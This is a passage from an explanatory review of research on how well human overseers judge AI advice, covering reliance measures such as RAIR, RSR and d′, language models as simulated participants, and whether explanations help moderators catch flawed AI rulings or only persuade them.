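- The *behavioural payoff*, B, is what the participant actually earned.

The difference between benchmark and baseline, Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of judgments. Guo and colleagues use it to scale the two losses:

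reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are measured in payoffs, so people aren't penalised for differences that don't affect the payoff. For example, if the AI and the person are both guessing, any level of reliance does equally badly.

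Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which an AI helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations had improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should help people tell which advice is likely to be wrong, instead of adjusting their overall trust.

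The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. In the main analysis, the ideal decision-maker learns from the same data it is scored on. Because almost every case is unique, it effectively knows the answers, which sets a standard no real person could meet. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with a more conservative benchmark that groups similar cases.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also consulting them. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a similar reliance loss. This is a little surprising, since people can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which pieces of advice are wrong. Guo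 and colleagues can only presume that the figure helped people judge when the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

Their third reanalysis covers an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and also predicted yes or no. Participants did better on the probabilities than on the predictions, and no fixed probability cut-off linked the two. So even if an overseer states her trust as an exact number, a researcher can't safely infer from it what the overseer will accept.

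### Measures that need a first judgment

Guo and colleagues assume that researchers know what the person would have decided without the AI. Several popular measures make the same assumption. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define the *switch fraction* as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to the AI's:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

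A high switch fraction can be good or bad, depending on whether the person or the AI was right. Gaole He and colleagues gave 249 people multiple-choice logic problems and an AI that was right on four of every six, and found that people who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less. Relying on it less was a mistake in this task, but might have been an advantage with a less accurate AI.

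Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take correctness into account with two measures, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

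Both would ideally be 1. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to recognise.

They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The four-cell table counts these cases as reliance.

Suppose Overseer D rules on each of the 100 posts before she sees the AI's ruling. She disagrees with 18 of its 80 correct rulings and 12 of its 20 flawed ones. After seeing the AI's rulings, she switches on 9 of the 18 and 3 of the 12, and she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her. Her switch fraction is 12/30, or 40%. Her RAIR is 9/18, or 50%, and her RSR is 9/12, or 75%.

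Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

RAIR was 30% without highlights and 39% with them (p = 0.05). RSR was 72% without them and 69% with them, not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that alone would also have significantly lowered RSR. But the standard error of the difference in RSR was about 4 percentage points, so the highlights may have lowered RSR by as much as 10 points, about as much as they raised RAIR.

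People without highlights kept their own answer about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. With only two possible answers, their RSR of 72% means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, and they switched to correct advice 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues also interpret the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice, but someone who never changes their mind has an RSR of 100%.

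In a task with two possible answers, RSR is the hit rate and 1 − RAIR is the false-alarm rate for cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. The highlights may have helped, but neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong.

RAIR and RSR usually can't be calculated for supervisors, because they see the AI's ruling as soon as they open a case. If D had worked this way, a researcher would know that she accepted 71 correct rulings and 11 flawed ones and rejected nine correct ones, but not how many of the correct rulings she would have disagreed with at first. The same final decisions would give her a RAIR of 0 if she had initially disagreed with only those nine, 50% if she had disagreed with 18, and 80% if she had disagreed with 45.

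Asking D to rule before she sees the AI's ruling would show a researcher how many of the 11 flawed rulings she accepted because of the AI. In this case, she would have made the same mistake on eight of them by herself. But she would have to decide every case twice, and judging first may change how she treats the AI's ruling. A site that only wants to know how many flawed rulings get past her can use the final count of 11 without collecting first judgments.

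### Which measures studies use

Raees and Papangelis's review, from April 2026, shows how little agreement there is on these measures. They counted the measures in 22 experiments on appropriate reliance:

| Measure | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

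Neither d′ nor c is on their list.

The review sorts the experiments into three views of reliance. Ten take what it calls the traditional view, which is based only on whether the AI's advice and the final decision were right. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. Two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who study how much technology dominates its users, whether the effect is good or bad. The same behaviour has a different name in each view. When a person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's correct one, it is "appropriate reliance" in the first view, "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

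The numbers can conflict as well. The main text of the review describes overreliance as agreeing with incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all initial disagreements. Overseer D's decisions give very different results depending on the definition:

| Definition | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
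| Share of all flawed rulings accepted, and of all correct rulings rejected | 11/20 = 55% | 9/80 = 11% |
| 1 − RSR and 1 − RAIR, after Schemmer and colleagues | 3/12 = 25% | 9/18 = 50% |
| Formulas in Raees and Papangelis | 3/30 = 10% | 9/30 = 30% |

D's main fault is accepting too much under the first definition, but rejecting too much under the other two. Guo and colleagues noticed a similar conflict in published experiments. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little, yet most of the mistakes researchers count come from accepting bad advice.

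Researchers are still adopting RAIR and RSR, including in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). Raees and Papangelis want the field to standardise its measures, and suggest a framework built around cases in which exactly one of the first judgment and the AI's advice is correct. This would make advice experiments easier to compare, but it wouldn't help with supervisors who make no first judgment. Researchers can still measure those supervisors' hit and false-alarm rates, and calculate d′ and c from them.

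The review also finds that researchers pay more attention to overreliance than to underreliance. All eight experiments that measured underreliance also measured overreliance, but five measured only overreliance. Two of those five tested interventions that the review lists as improving appropriate reliance. One was cognitive forcing, which includes making people decide before they see the AI's advice, and the other concerned the mental effort of checking the AI. The review doesn't list RAIR as a measure for either experiment. A drop in overreliance alone can't show whether people got better at spotting bad advice or just rejected more advice, good or bad.

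## Lay people and language models as proxies for the real overseer

The scores described so far apply to the people who took part in the experiment, who are rarely moderators. This is partly because studying real moderators is expensive, and partly because the results may be out of date once the site changes its AI system or interface. A site that wants to know whether precedents would help its moderators therefore has to assume that they would respond to precedents as the participants did.

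Researchers make three kinds of substitution: testing lay people instead of experts, setting a simple task instead of the real one, and using a language model to simulate people. Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy sorts studies of explanations into those with experts on real tasks, those with lay people on simplified tasks, and those with no people. This ties the choice of person to the choice of task, but a study can change one without the other, for example by giving real moderators a simplified task or giving students a real moderation queue.

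### A simple task for the real one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simple task with a real one. They showed online participants 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong about six of the meals. Its explanations either listed the main ingredients it had recognised or showed four meals it classed as similar. The second kind is close to a precedent explanation.

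In the simple task, participants knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often use this task to test whether an explanation helps people understand a system. In the real task, participants judged the meals themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation next to each photograph.

Participants in the prediction task preferred and trusted the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, even though they were better at recognising the AI's errors when it showed similar meals. A researcher who ran only the prediction task would therefore have been wrong about which explanation people trust when they make decisions, but would have happened to pick the one that helped them more.

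Buçinca and colleagues had expected a mismatch because the prediction task makes people study the explanation, while someone making a real decision can ignore it. A moderator with a few hundred posts waiting might do so. Watching people closely may also change what they do. In a third study, participants described their thoughts aloud as they decided, and the researchers suspect that this made them think harder than usual.

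### Lay people for experts

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which lay people checked a language model's answers. They work on *scalable oversight*, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, so they chose questions that most participants couldn't answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

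In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific answered four questions each. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer. Half of them first read arguments the model wrote for both answers.

Participants got 55% of the questions right by themselves and 71% after talking to the model. They would have got 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly.

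These results also give a rough hit rate of 38%, since each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got it right. The overall accuracy implies that participants rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers, so their d′ was about 0.6. That figure overstates how well they detected errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's replies had supported the right answer. Recchia and colleagues found only 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer from what it told them.

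In an exploratory analysis, participants who read both arguments did better when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, and their Brier scores were worse. Recchia and colleagues think the other group had better Brier scores because it deferred to the model more confidently, which improves the score when the model is right three times out of four.

People in the second study had more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question, or about $89,000 in total before bonuses. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and revised the probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the model was "correct most of the time, but not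 all of the time". Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

Final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, not a significant difference. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. A shorter conference version, also called *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), quotes notes from several participants who had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as a sign that it was right. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought that only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

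Another ten people answered the questions with online research alone and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and wasn't part of the randomised comparison, but it is the pattern one would expect if seeing the model's answers pulled everyone's scores towards the model's 75%.

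A trained moderator might do better than these participants, since Recchia and colleagues say the bias may not extend to expert judges. Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues suggests why. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, their conversations averaged 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, though the longer conversations may just mean that those questions were harder.

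If so, the share of bad rulings a person catches depends heavily on what they know that the model doesn't, which is where experts and lay people differ most. Studies with lay participants would then tend to underestimate how many bad rulings a trained moderator catches. Lay participants are a better proxy for an overseer judging cases beyond her expertise.

It is harder to guess how expertise changes the effect of an explanation. An expert may benefit more because she can check the reasoning steps against the site's rules, or less because she would have noticed the error anyway. Neither study used expert overseers, so neither shows which is more likely.

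### How a simulated-user study works

A *simulated user* is a language model prompted to respond as a participant would. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini as simulated users to compare explanation methods across 24,560 experimental settings for only about $7.

To simulate the moderator, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Write a *persona*, a description of the person the model should imitate. It might say how long she has been a moderator and how often she checks the system's rulings. The method in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has a model write biographies for 50 personas without seeing the study, so that the study's questions can't shape them.
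2. Show the model what a human participant would see, which here is the landlord post, the ruling and any explanation. The researcher also has to decide whether to start a new conversation for each case or let the model see its earlier answers, as a person would remember hers.
3. Force a choice between fixed options, such as "approve" and "reject", and record any other reply as missing.
4. Repeat the prompt many times, because a model can respond differently each time. With some models, the researcher can instead read off the probability of each option.
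5. Swap the order of the options in half of the runs and average the results, since models often favour an option because of its position or letter.
6. Compare the results with how people responded to the same material.

The last step is essential for drawing conclusions about people. It matters less if the site plans to have a language model approve the rulings itself, because the researcher then wants to know how the model behaves. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), simulated responses depend on the model, the persona, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format. A result from one setup may not hold if any of these changes.

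Which people the model is supposed to represent also matters. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who asked an AI agent to carry out the same tasks. It concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies.

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to classify irises and rate the explanations they were given. The explanations either listed how much each measurement of the flower had mattered or showed similar flowers, and in some cases there was no explanation. They also ran GPT-4o and a Mistral model 38 times each, although repeating a prompt 38 times is not the same as asking 38 people.

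People and models all rated both explanation styles above no explanation. But GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly between the two styles on all five questions, while people's differed significantly on none. On how understandable the explanations were, the test statistic, which compares differences between conditions with variation within them, was 5,385 for GPT-4o and 23 for people. This suggests that GPT-4o's 38 runs gave almost identical ratings within each condition. A researcher who used only GPT-4o would have concluded that one style was better, although the human ratings showed no clear difference.

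People also classified the flowers more accurately with an explanation than without one, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not change significantly. A simulated moderator could have the same problem. If the model can already tell that a ruling is wrong, its results won't measure how much an explanation would help a person who doesn't recognize the error.

### Three tests of a proxy

Whether a proxy resembles people closely enough depends on the purpose. The loosest test is whether each effect has the same direction as in people. A stricter test is whether all the conditions rank in the same order, and the strictest is whether the effects are the same size.

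Suppose a site measures how often people approve rulings in the three versions of the moderator's job, and then tries three proxies:

| Approval rate | People | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling only | 70% | 85% | 30% | 50% |
| Ruling with precedents | 74% | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Ruling with reasoning steps | 80% | 90% | 85% | 60% |

Both explanations increase approvals by all three proxies, as they do for people. Proxy 1 approves more often with precedents than with reasoning steps, which is the reverse of people's ranking. Proxy 2 has the same ranking as people, but the effects are much larger. Reasoning steps raise its approval rate by 55 percentage points, compared with only 10 for people.

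Proxy 3 passes all three tests, but its approval rate is 20 points too low in every version. This would be a problem for calculating d′, which depends on the rates themselves as well as on how much they change. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, raising the hit rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to d′, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds 0.61. A proxy could therefore match the change in the hit rate exactly and still give the wrong estimate of how much an explanation improved sensitivity.

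Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review how language models have done on tests like these in social science. In the largest comparison they found, of 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If one model had both rates, a significant effect in a simulation would be almost no evidence of an effect in people. A site testing a dozen explanation styles, most of which make no difference, could easily find a dozen apparent effects.

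Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons between effects simulated with language models and effects found in people. The correlations were roughly 0.5 and 0.85, and in both comparisons the models overestimated the size of the effects.

### The Rel-A.I. replication

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested simulated users' reliance by replicating part of Rel-A.I., a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues. In the original study, 50 people saw a question and only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

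The questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law, and the AI's wording was strong, moderate or weak. This gives 15 combinations, each with a published reliance rate. People relied on strongly worded answers 77 percentage points more often than on weakly worded ones. The subject mattered much less than the wording. For example, reliance was 7 to 9 points higher for college mathematics than for law.

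Wang and Hu gave the 90 published questions to several open models. In the version with balanced option order, they calculated each model's probability of relying on the answer. They then measured how far the models were from the 15 human rates, on average, and from the 30 differences between pairs of subjects:

| | Average error in reliance rates (points) | Average error in subject differences (points) | Rank correlation with human rates |
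|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 32B | 35.5 | 20.0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.5 | 9.1 | 0.40 |
| Repeat of the human study (expected) | 2.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Assuming that the subject makes no difference | – | 4.6 | – |

Even the best of these models, Mistral Small, matched the human subject differences less closely than a guess of no differences would have. In a separate version, Wang and Hu sampled the models' answers, and a tiny Qwen model scored 4.6 by choosing to look up every answer. The subject differences are hard to measure with only 50 people, so even a repeat of the human study would be off by 3.5 points.

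Mistral Small did better at matching the direction of the wording effect. Like people, it relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly worded ones in all five subjects, but the average difference was about 32 points, less than half the human one.

The high rank correlations for three of the models come mostly from wording. A rule that ignored the subject and used only the average human rate for each wording would reach a correlation of 0.94. A model can therefore rank the 15 combinations well simply by relying more on confidently worded answers.

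For subjects, only eight of the 30 human differences were clear enough to test their direction. Mistral Small got four right and Qwen 7B got seven. All eight compare mathematics or algebra with one of the other three subjects, so a model could get every one right by favouring mathematical questions.

The results also depended on the setup. Swapping the two options changed the reliance rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model, and by as much as 25 points for a single combination. Shifts this large match many of the subject differences Wang and Hu were trying to reproduce. Using a varied set of personas reduced the error of Phi 3.5 mini, a small model, from 37.8 to 20.0 points on the reliance rates, but increased it from 10.3 to 17.2 on the subject differences.

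Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters and none of the leading commercial ones, which might do better. They had no records of individual participants' choices, so they estimated the error of a repeat study by treating every choice as independent. For some of their tests, they also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, because the published materials didn't include this. They conclude that their results don't support replacing people with the models they tested, but they don't extend this conclusion to simulated users in general.

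Matching all 15 of these rates wouldn't show that a model catches errors as often as people do, because the rates don't distinguish between correct and incorrect answers.

### Why an earlier replication looked better

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, was more encouraging. It used seven language models to repeat an experiment by Celar and Byrne on *causal explanations*, which state what led to the AI's decision, and *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have changed it. The cases were either familiar (whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving) or unfamiliar (whether a chemical was safe).

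Participants in the original experiment rated how helpful the explanations were in 16 cases. They then predicted the AI's decision in 16 new cases and stated their confidence in each prediction. The models did the same, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues checked whether the models' responses led to the same statistical conclusions about familiarity and explanation type as the participants' responses.

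The paper reports that language models can replicate most of the original conclusions. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each matched six out of nine. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six out of nine is not a demanding standard. If each match were a coin flip, a single model would have about a 25% chance of matching at least six, and the best of seven independent models would do so about 87% of the time. The real odds are different, since the models aren't independent and the outcomes aren't coin flips.

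The models did best on the predictions and worst on the confidence ratings, which are the closest of the three measures to trust. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note that the original experiment may have been in the models' training data, and that their method can't measure real trust.

This result is compatible with Wang and Hu's. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues mainly asked whether the models led to the same conclusions as people about which effects exist and in which direction, while Wang and Hu also measured effect sizes. When the 2024 study compared ratings directly, it also found differences between the models and people. The tasks differed too, since one was to predict an AI's decision from an explanation and the other was to decide whether to rely on an answer. Better models can't explain the 2024 study's more encouraging result, because one of its two best was Qwen 2 72B, and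 Wang and Hu tested a later Qwen model of the same size.

### Correcting a proxy with human data

A proxy can still be useful even if its responses don't match people's. Researchers can use simulations to choose which designs to test on people. To combine simulated and human responses, Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*. The researcher collects both kinds of response for a small set of cases, measures the difference between them, and uses it to correct the simulated results for a larger set.

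Suppose a simulated moderator approves 60% of 2,000 rulings. Real moderators review a random 200 of them and approve 75%, while the simulated moderator approves 62% of the same 200. The simplest correction adds the 13-point difference to the 60%, for an estimate of 73%. If the 200 rulings are a fair sample, the simulated moderator's tendency to reject too many rulings doesn't bias this estimate.

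The correction works best when the proxy tends to approve and reject the same rulings as the moderators. If its choices are unrelated to theirs, adding the 2,000 simulated decisions gives an estimate no better than the 75% from the real moderators alone.

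## When an explanation informs an overseer and when it only persuades

A convincing explanation is evidence that a ruling is right only if wrong rulings tend to come with less convincing ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a moderator's trust should change when an explanation convinces her:

P(right | convinced) = P(convinced | right) × P(right) / [P(convinced | right) × P(right) + P(convinced | wrong) × P(wrong)]

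Suppose an AI system gets 80% of its rulings right, and its explanations convince an overseer in 90% of the cases where the ruling is right and 85% of the cases where it is wrong. Out of 1,000 rulings, she finds 720 right ones and 170 wrong ones convincing, so a ruling that convinces her has a 720/890, or 81%, chance of being right. She should trust it only one percentage point more than before she read the explanation.

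Now suppose the explanation contains something she can check, such as a quotation from the post and the wording of the rule it supposedly breaks. Such explanations pass her check for 90% of correct rulings but only 30% of wrong ones. A pass should raise her trust to 92%, and a failure should lower it to 36%.

| | Convinces or passes, right rulings | Convinces or passes, wrong rulings | Trust if it does | Trust if it doesn't |
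|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| Checkable explanation | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |

If approving a flawed ruling is as bad as blocking a correct one, the overseer should approve whether or not the persuasive explanation convinces her. If approving a flawed ruling is ten times as bad, she should reject any ruling with more than a 9% chance of a flaw, and here that means rejecting whether or not she is convinced. The checkable explanation changes her decision in both cases, since she should approve if it passes the check and reject if it fails.

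In practice, the moderator doesn't know these percentages. She knows that an explanation convinced her, but not how often explanations for wrong rulings convince her. She could learn this only if someone told her afterwards which rulings were wrong.

### Three effects on what an overseer approves

An explanation can give the moderator better evidence about the ruling, which raises her sensitivity (d′). Fluent, detailed text can also make the system seem competent in general, so she needs stronger signs of a problem before she rejects any ruling. That raises her criterion (c) without changing d′. An explanation can also make rulings easier to check, so that she checks ones she would otherwise have approved unread.

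Suppose 80% of the rulings are correct, and the overseer has time to check half of them and approves the rest unread. She rejects 80% of the flawed rulings she checks and 10% of the correct ones. The table shows how each effect might change her results.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 5% | 88% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Better evidence: each check rejects 96% of flawed and 2% of correct rulings | 48% | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
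| Cue of competence: she rejects less readily | 25% | 2% | 93% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cheaper checking: she checks 90% of rulings | 72% | 9% | 78% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

An overseer's approval rate rises both when an explanation gives her better evidence and when it merely impresses her. d′ distinguishes these two cases, but it also rises when checking takes less time, even if she is no better at judging the rulings she checks. A researcher can separate the effect of better evidence from that of faster checking by giving her enough time to check every ruling. Any benefit from faster checking would then disappear, leaving only the benefit of better evidence.

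### Early experiments with confidence and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether information about a single prediction helps people decide whether to trust it. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's, in some conditions without seeing what the AI had predicted. Half the participants saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

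Participants who saw the AI's confidence score chose its prediction more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80%. Those who didn't see the score chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. The score matched the AI's accuracy well, so showing it improved trust calibration, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level. The task format also matters because, with two possible answers, an AI picks the likelier one, so its confidence is never below 50%. If both mistakes are equally bad, a well-calibrated score alone never justifies overruling the AI. The score can only show a person which cases to examine more closely, which helps only if they know something the AI doesn't.

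A second experiment replaced the score with a *local explanation*, a chart of how much each attribute had pushed a particular prediction up or down. Zhang and colleagues hoped the chart would look visibly mixed when the prediction was uncertain. They found no sign that it improved trust calibration or accuracy, but they compared only nine people who saw it with two other groups of nine. An experiment this small could easily miss a useful effect.

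Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) reports the best-known result of this kind. It used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so participants would gain little by following the AI blindly. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, even when they saw only its answer and confidence, without an explanation. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers whether right or wrong, as would be expected if people took an explanation as a general sign that the AI was competent.

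### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld, who both worked on that experiment, later proposed a reason for such results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most research had instead aimed to show how the AI reached its answer.

The main example is a maze. If an AI says there is a way out, a person can either believe it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many hard problems in computer science have this structure. For example, it can take a very long time to work out how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly.

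The same style of explanation can let an overseer verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the overseer can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, an overseer who reads only the highlights will miss that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

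Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. In their view, even a faithful explanation helps only if the person can use it to check the answer, and a justification the AI made up afterwards is good enough if it allows that check.

To support the theory, they examine 29 combinations of study and task for *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In 21 of these, the explanations did not enable verification and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanations enabled verification and the team achieved it. In the other three, including both of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the team also achieved it, but the explanations may not have been the reason.

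The evidence fits this pattern less neatly than it appears to. Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations enabled verification, after the studies' results had been published. One of their five successes is the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which may not have involved much verification if Recchia and colleagues are right that people deferred to the model on questions they couldn't answer.

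Fok and Weld's standard of complementary performance is also demanding, because an explanation can fall short of it and still be useful to an overseer. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, and its explanations pass the moderator's check for 80% of its correct rulings and 40% of its wrong ones. If she rejects every ruling whose explanation fails, she judges 76% of cases correctly, compared with 80% if she approves everything. But a failed check more than doubles the chance that the ruling is flawed, from 20% to 43%. If a missed flaw is five times as bad as a false alarm, she should approve rulings that pass the check and reject those that fail.

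Fok and Weld acknowledge several limits to verification. It can be one-sided, because finding that a route crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. An AI can be right for the wrong reason, so an overseer who spots the bad reason may reject a good answer. Nobody can verify a prediction that someone will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the overseer nor the AI can observe. An AI can also be wrong for a plausible reason, which they think is why explanations so rarely expose errors.

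The landlord post is an example of the last problem. The moderator can verify every fact in the system's reasoning, but the ruling may still be wrong because it also depends on judging whether the post is harassment or protest. An explanation like this can help her catch a ruling based on an invented home address, but not one that misclassifies the post despite having the facts right.

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also argues for verification over explanations produced after the fact, but it defines verification as qualified experts testing a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would give the moderator an overall accuracy figure but no way to check the ruling in front of her.

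### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain from a right answer. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

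Five experiments with 731 online participants tested this account. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in the main experiments. Its explanation was a route, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Participants could therefore find out for certain whether the AI was right by following the whole route, and the experiments examined whether they would make that effort.

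In the first experiment, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. Highlighting the route on the maze clearly reduced overreliance in the large mazes, which were 50 squares across. It made no difference in the small ones, where people could easily find the exit themselves. In the medium ones, the estimated effect was a reduction, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

In the second experiment, another 170 people got the route in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted. In an exploratory analysis, they did no better than people who saw no explanation. The written and highlighted routes contain the same information, so this is good evidence that the effort of checking an explanation matters separately from what it contains.

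Benefits also mattered. In the fourth experiment, 114 people could earn either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. In the fifth, people assigned a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to understand and to explanations for harder mazes.

The most dramatic result came from the small third experiment, in which the 15 participants who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. But software that can detect the crossing could reject the suggestion without the overseer's help. A real system usually can't detect which of its answers are wrong, so it can't mark them for the overseer.

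Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured overreliance, which can fall just because people reject more of the AI's suggestions. In the large mazes, highlighted routes also made people's final answers more accurate, so more rejection alone probably doesn't explain the fall. If people had only become more suspicious, they would also have rejected many correct suggestions, which outnumbered the wrong ones four to one.

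It is less clear how much time an explanation could save a moderator. The landlord post takes a few seconds to read and the hard part is judging it, so quoting a sentence from it would save her very little time. If the system had removed a two-hour video, an explanation that gave the exact minute of the alleged threat would save her much more. She might then check rulings that she would otherwise have approved without watching the video.

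On both accounts, explanations help when they make checking easy, but the two disagree about how often that is possible. Fok and Weld think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier researchers had tested only a narrow range of tasks, which may account for some of the cases where explanations didn't help. Experiments with mazes can't settle the disagreement, because anyone can check the answer to a maze. A better test would vary how hard it is to check the answer in a task that also calls for judgment.

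### Confidence labels that mislead

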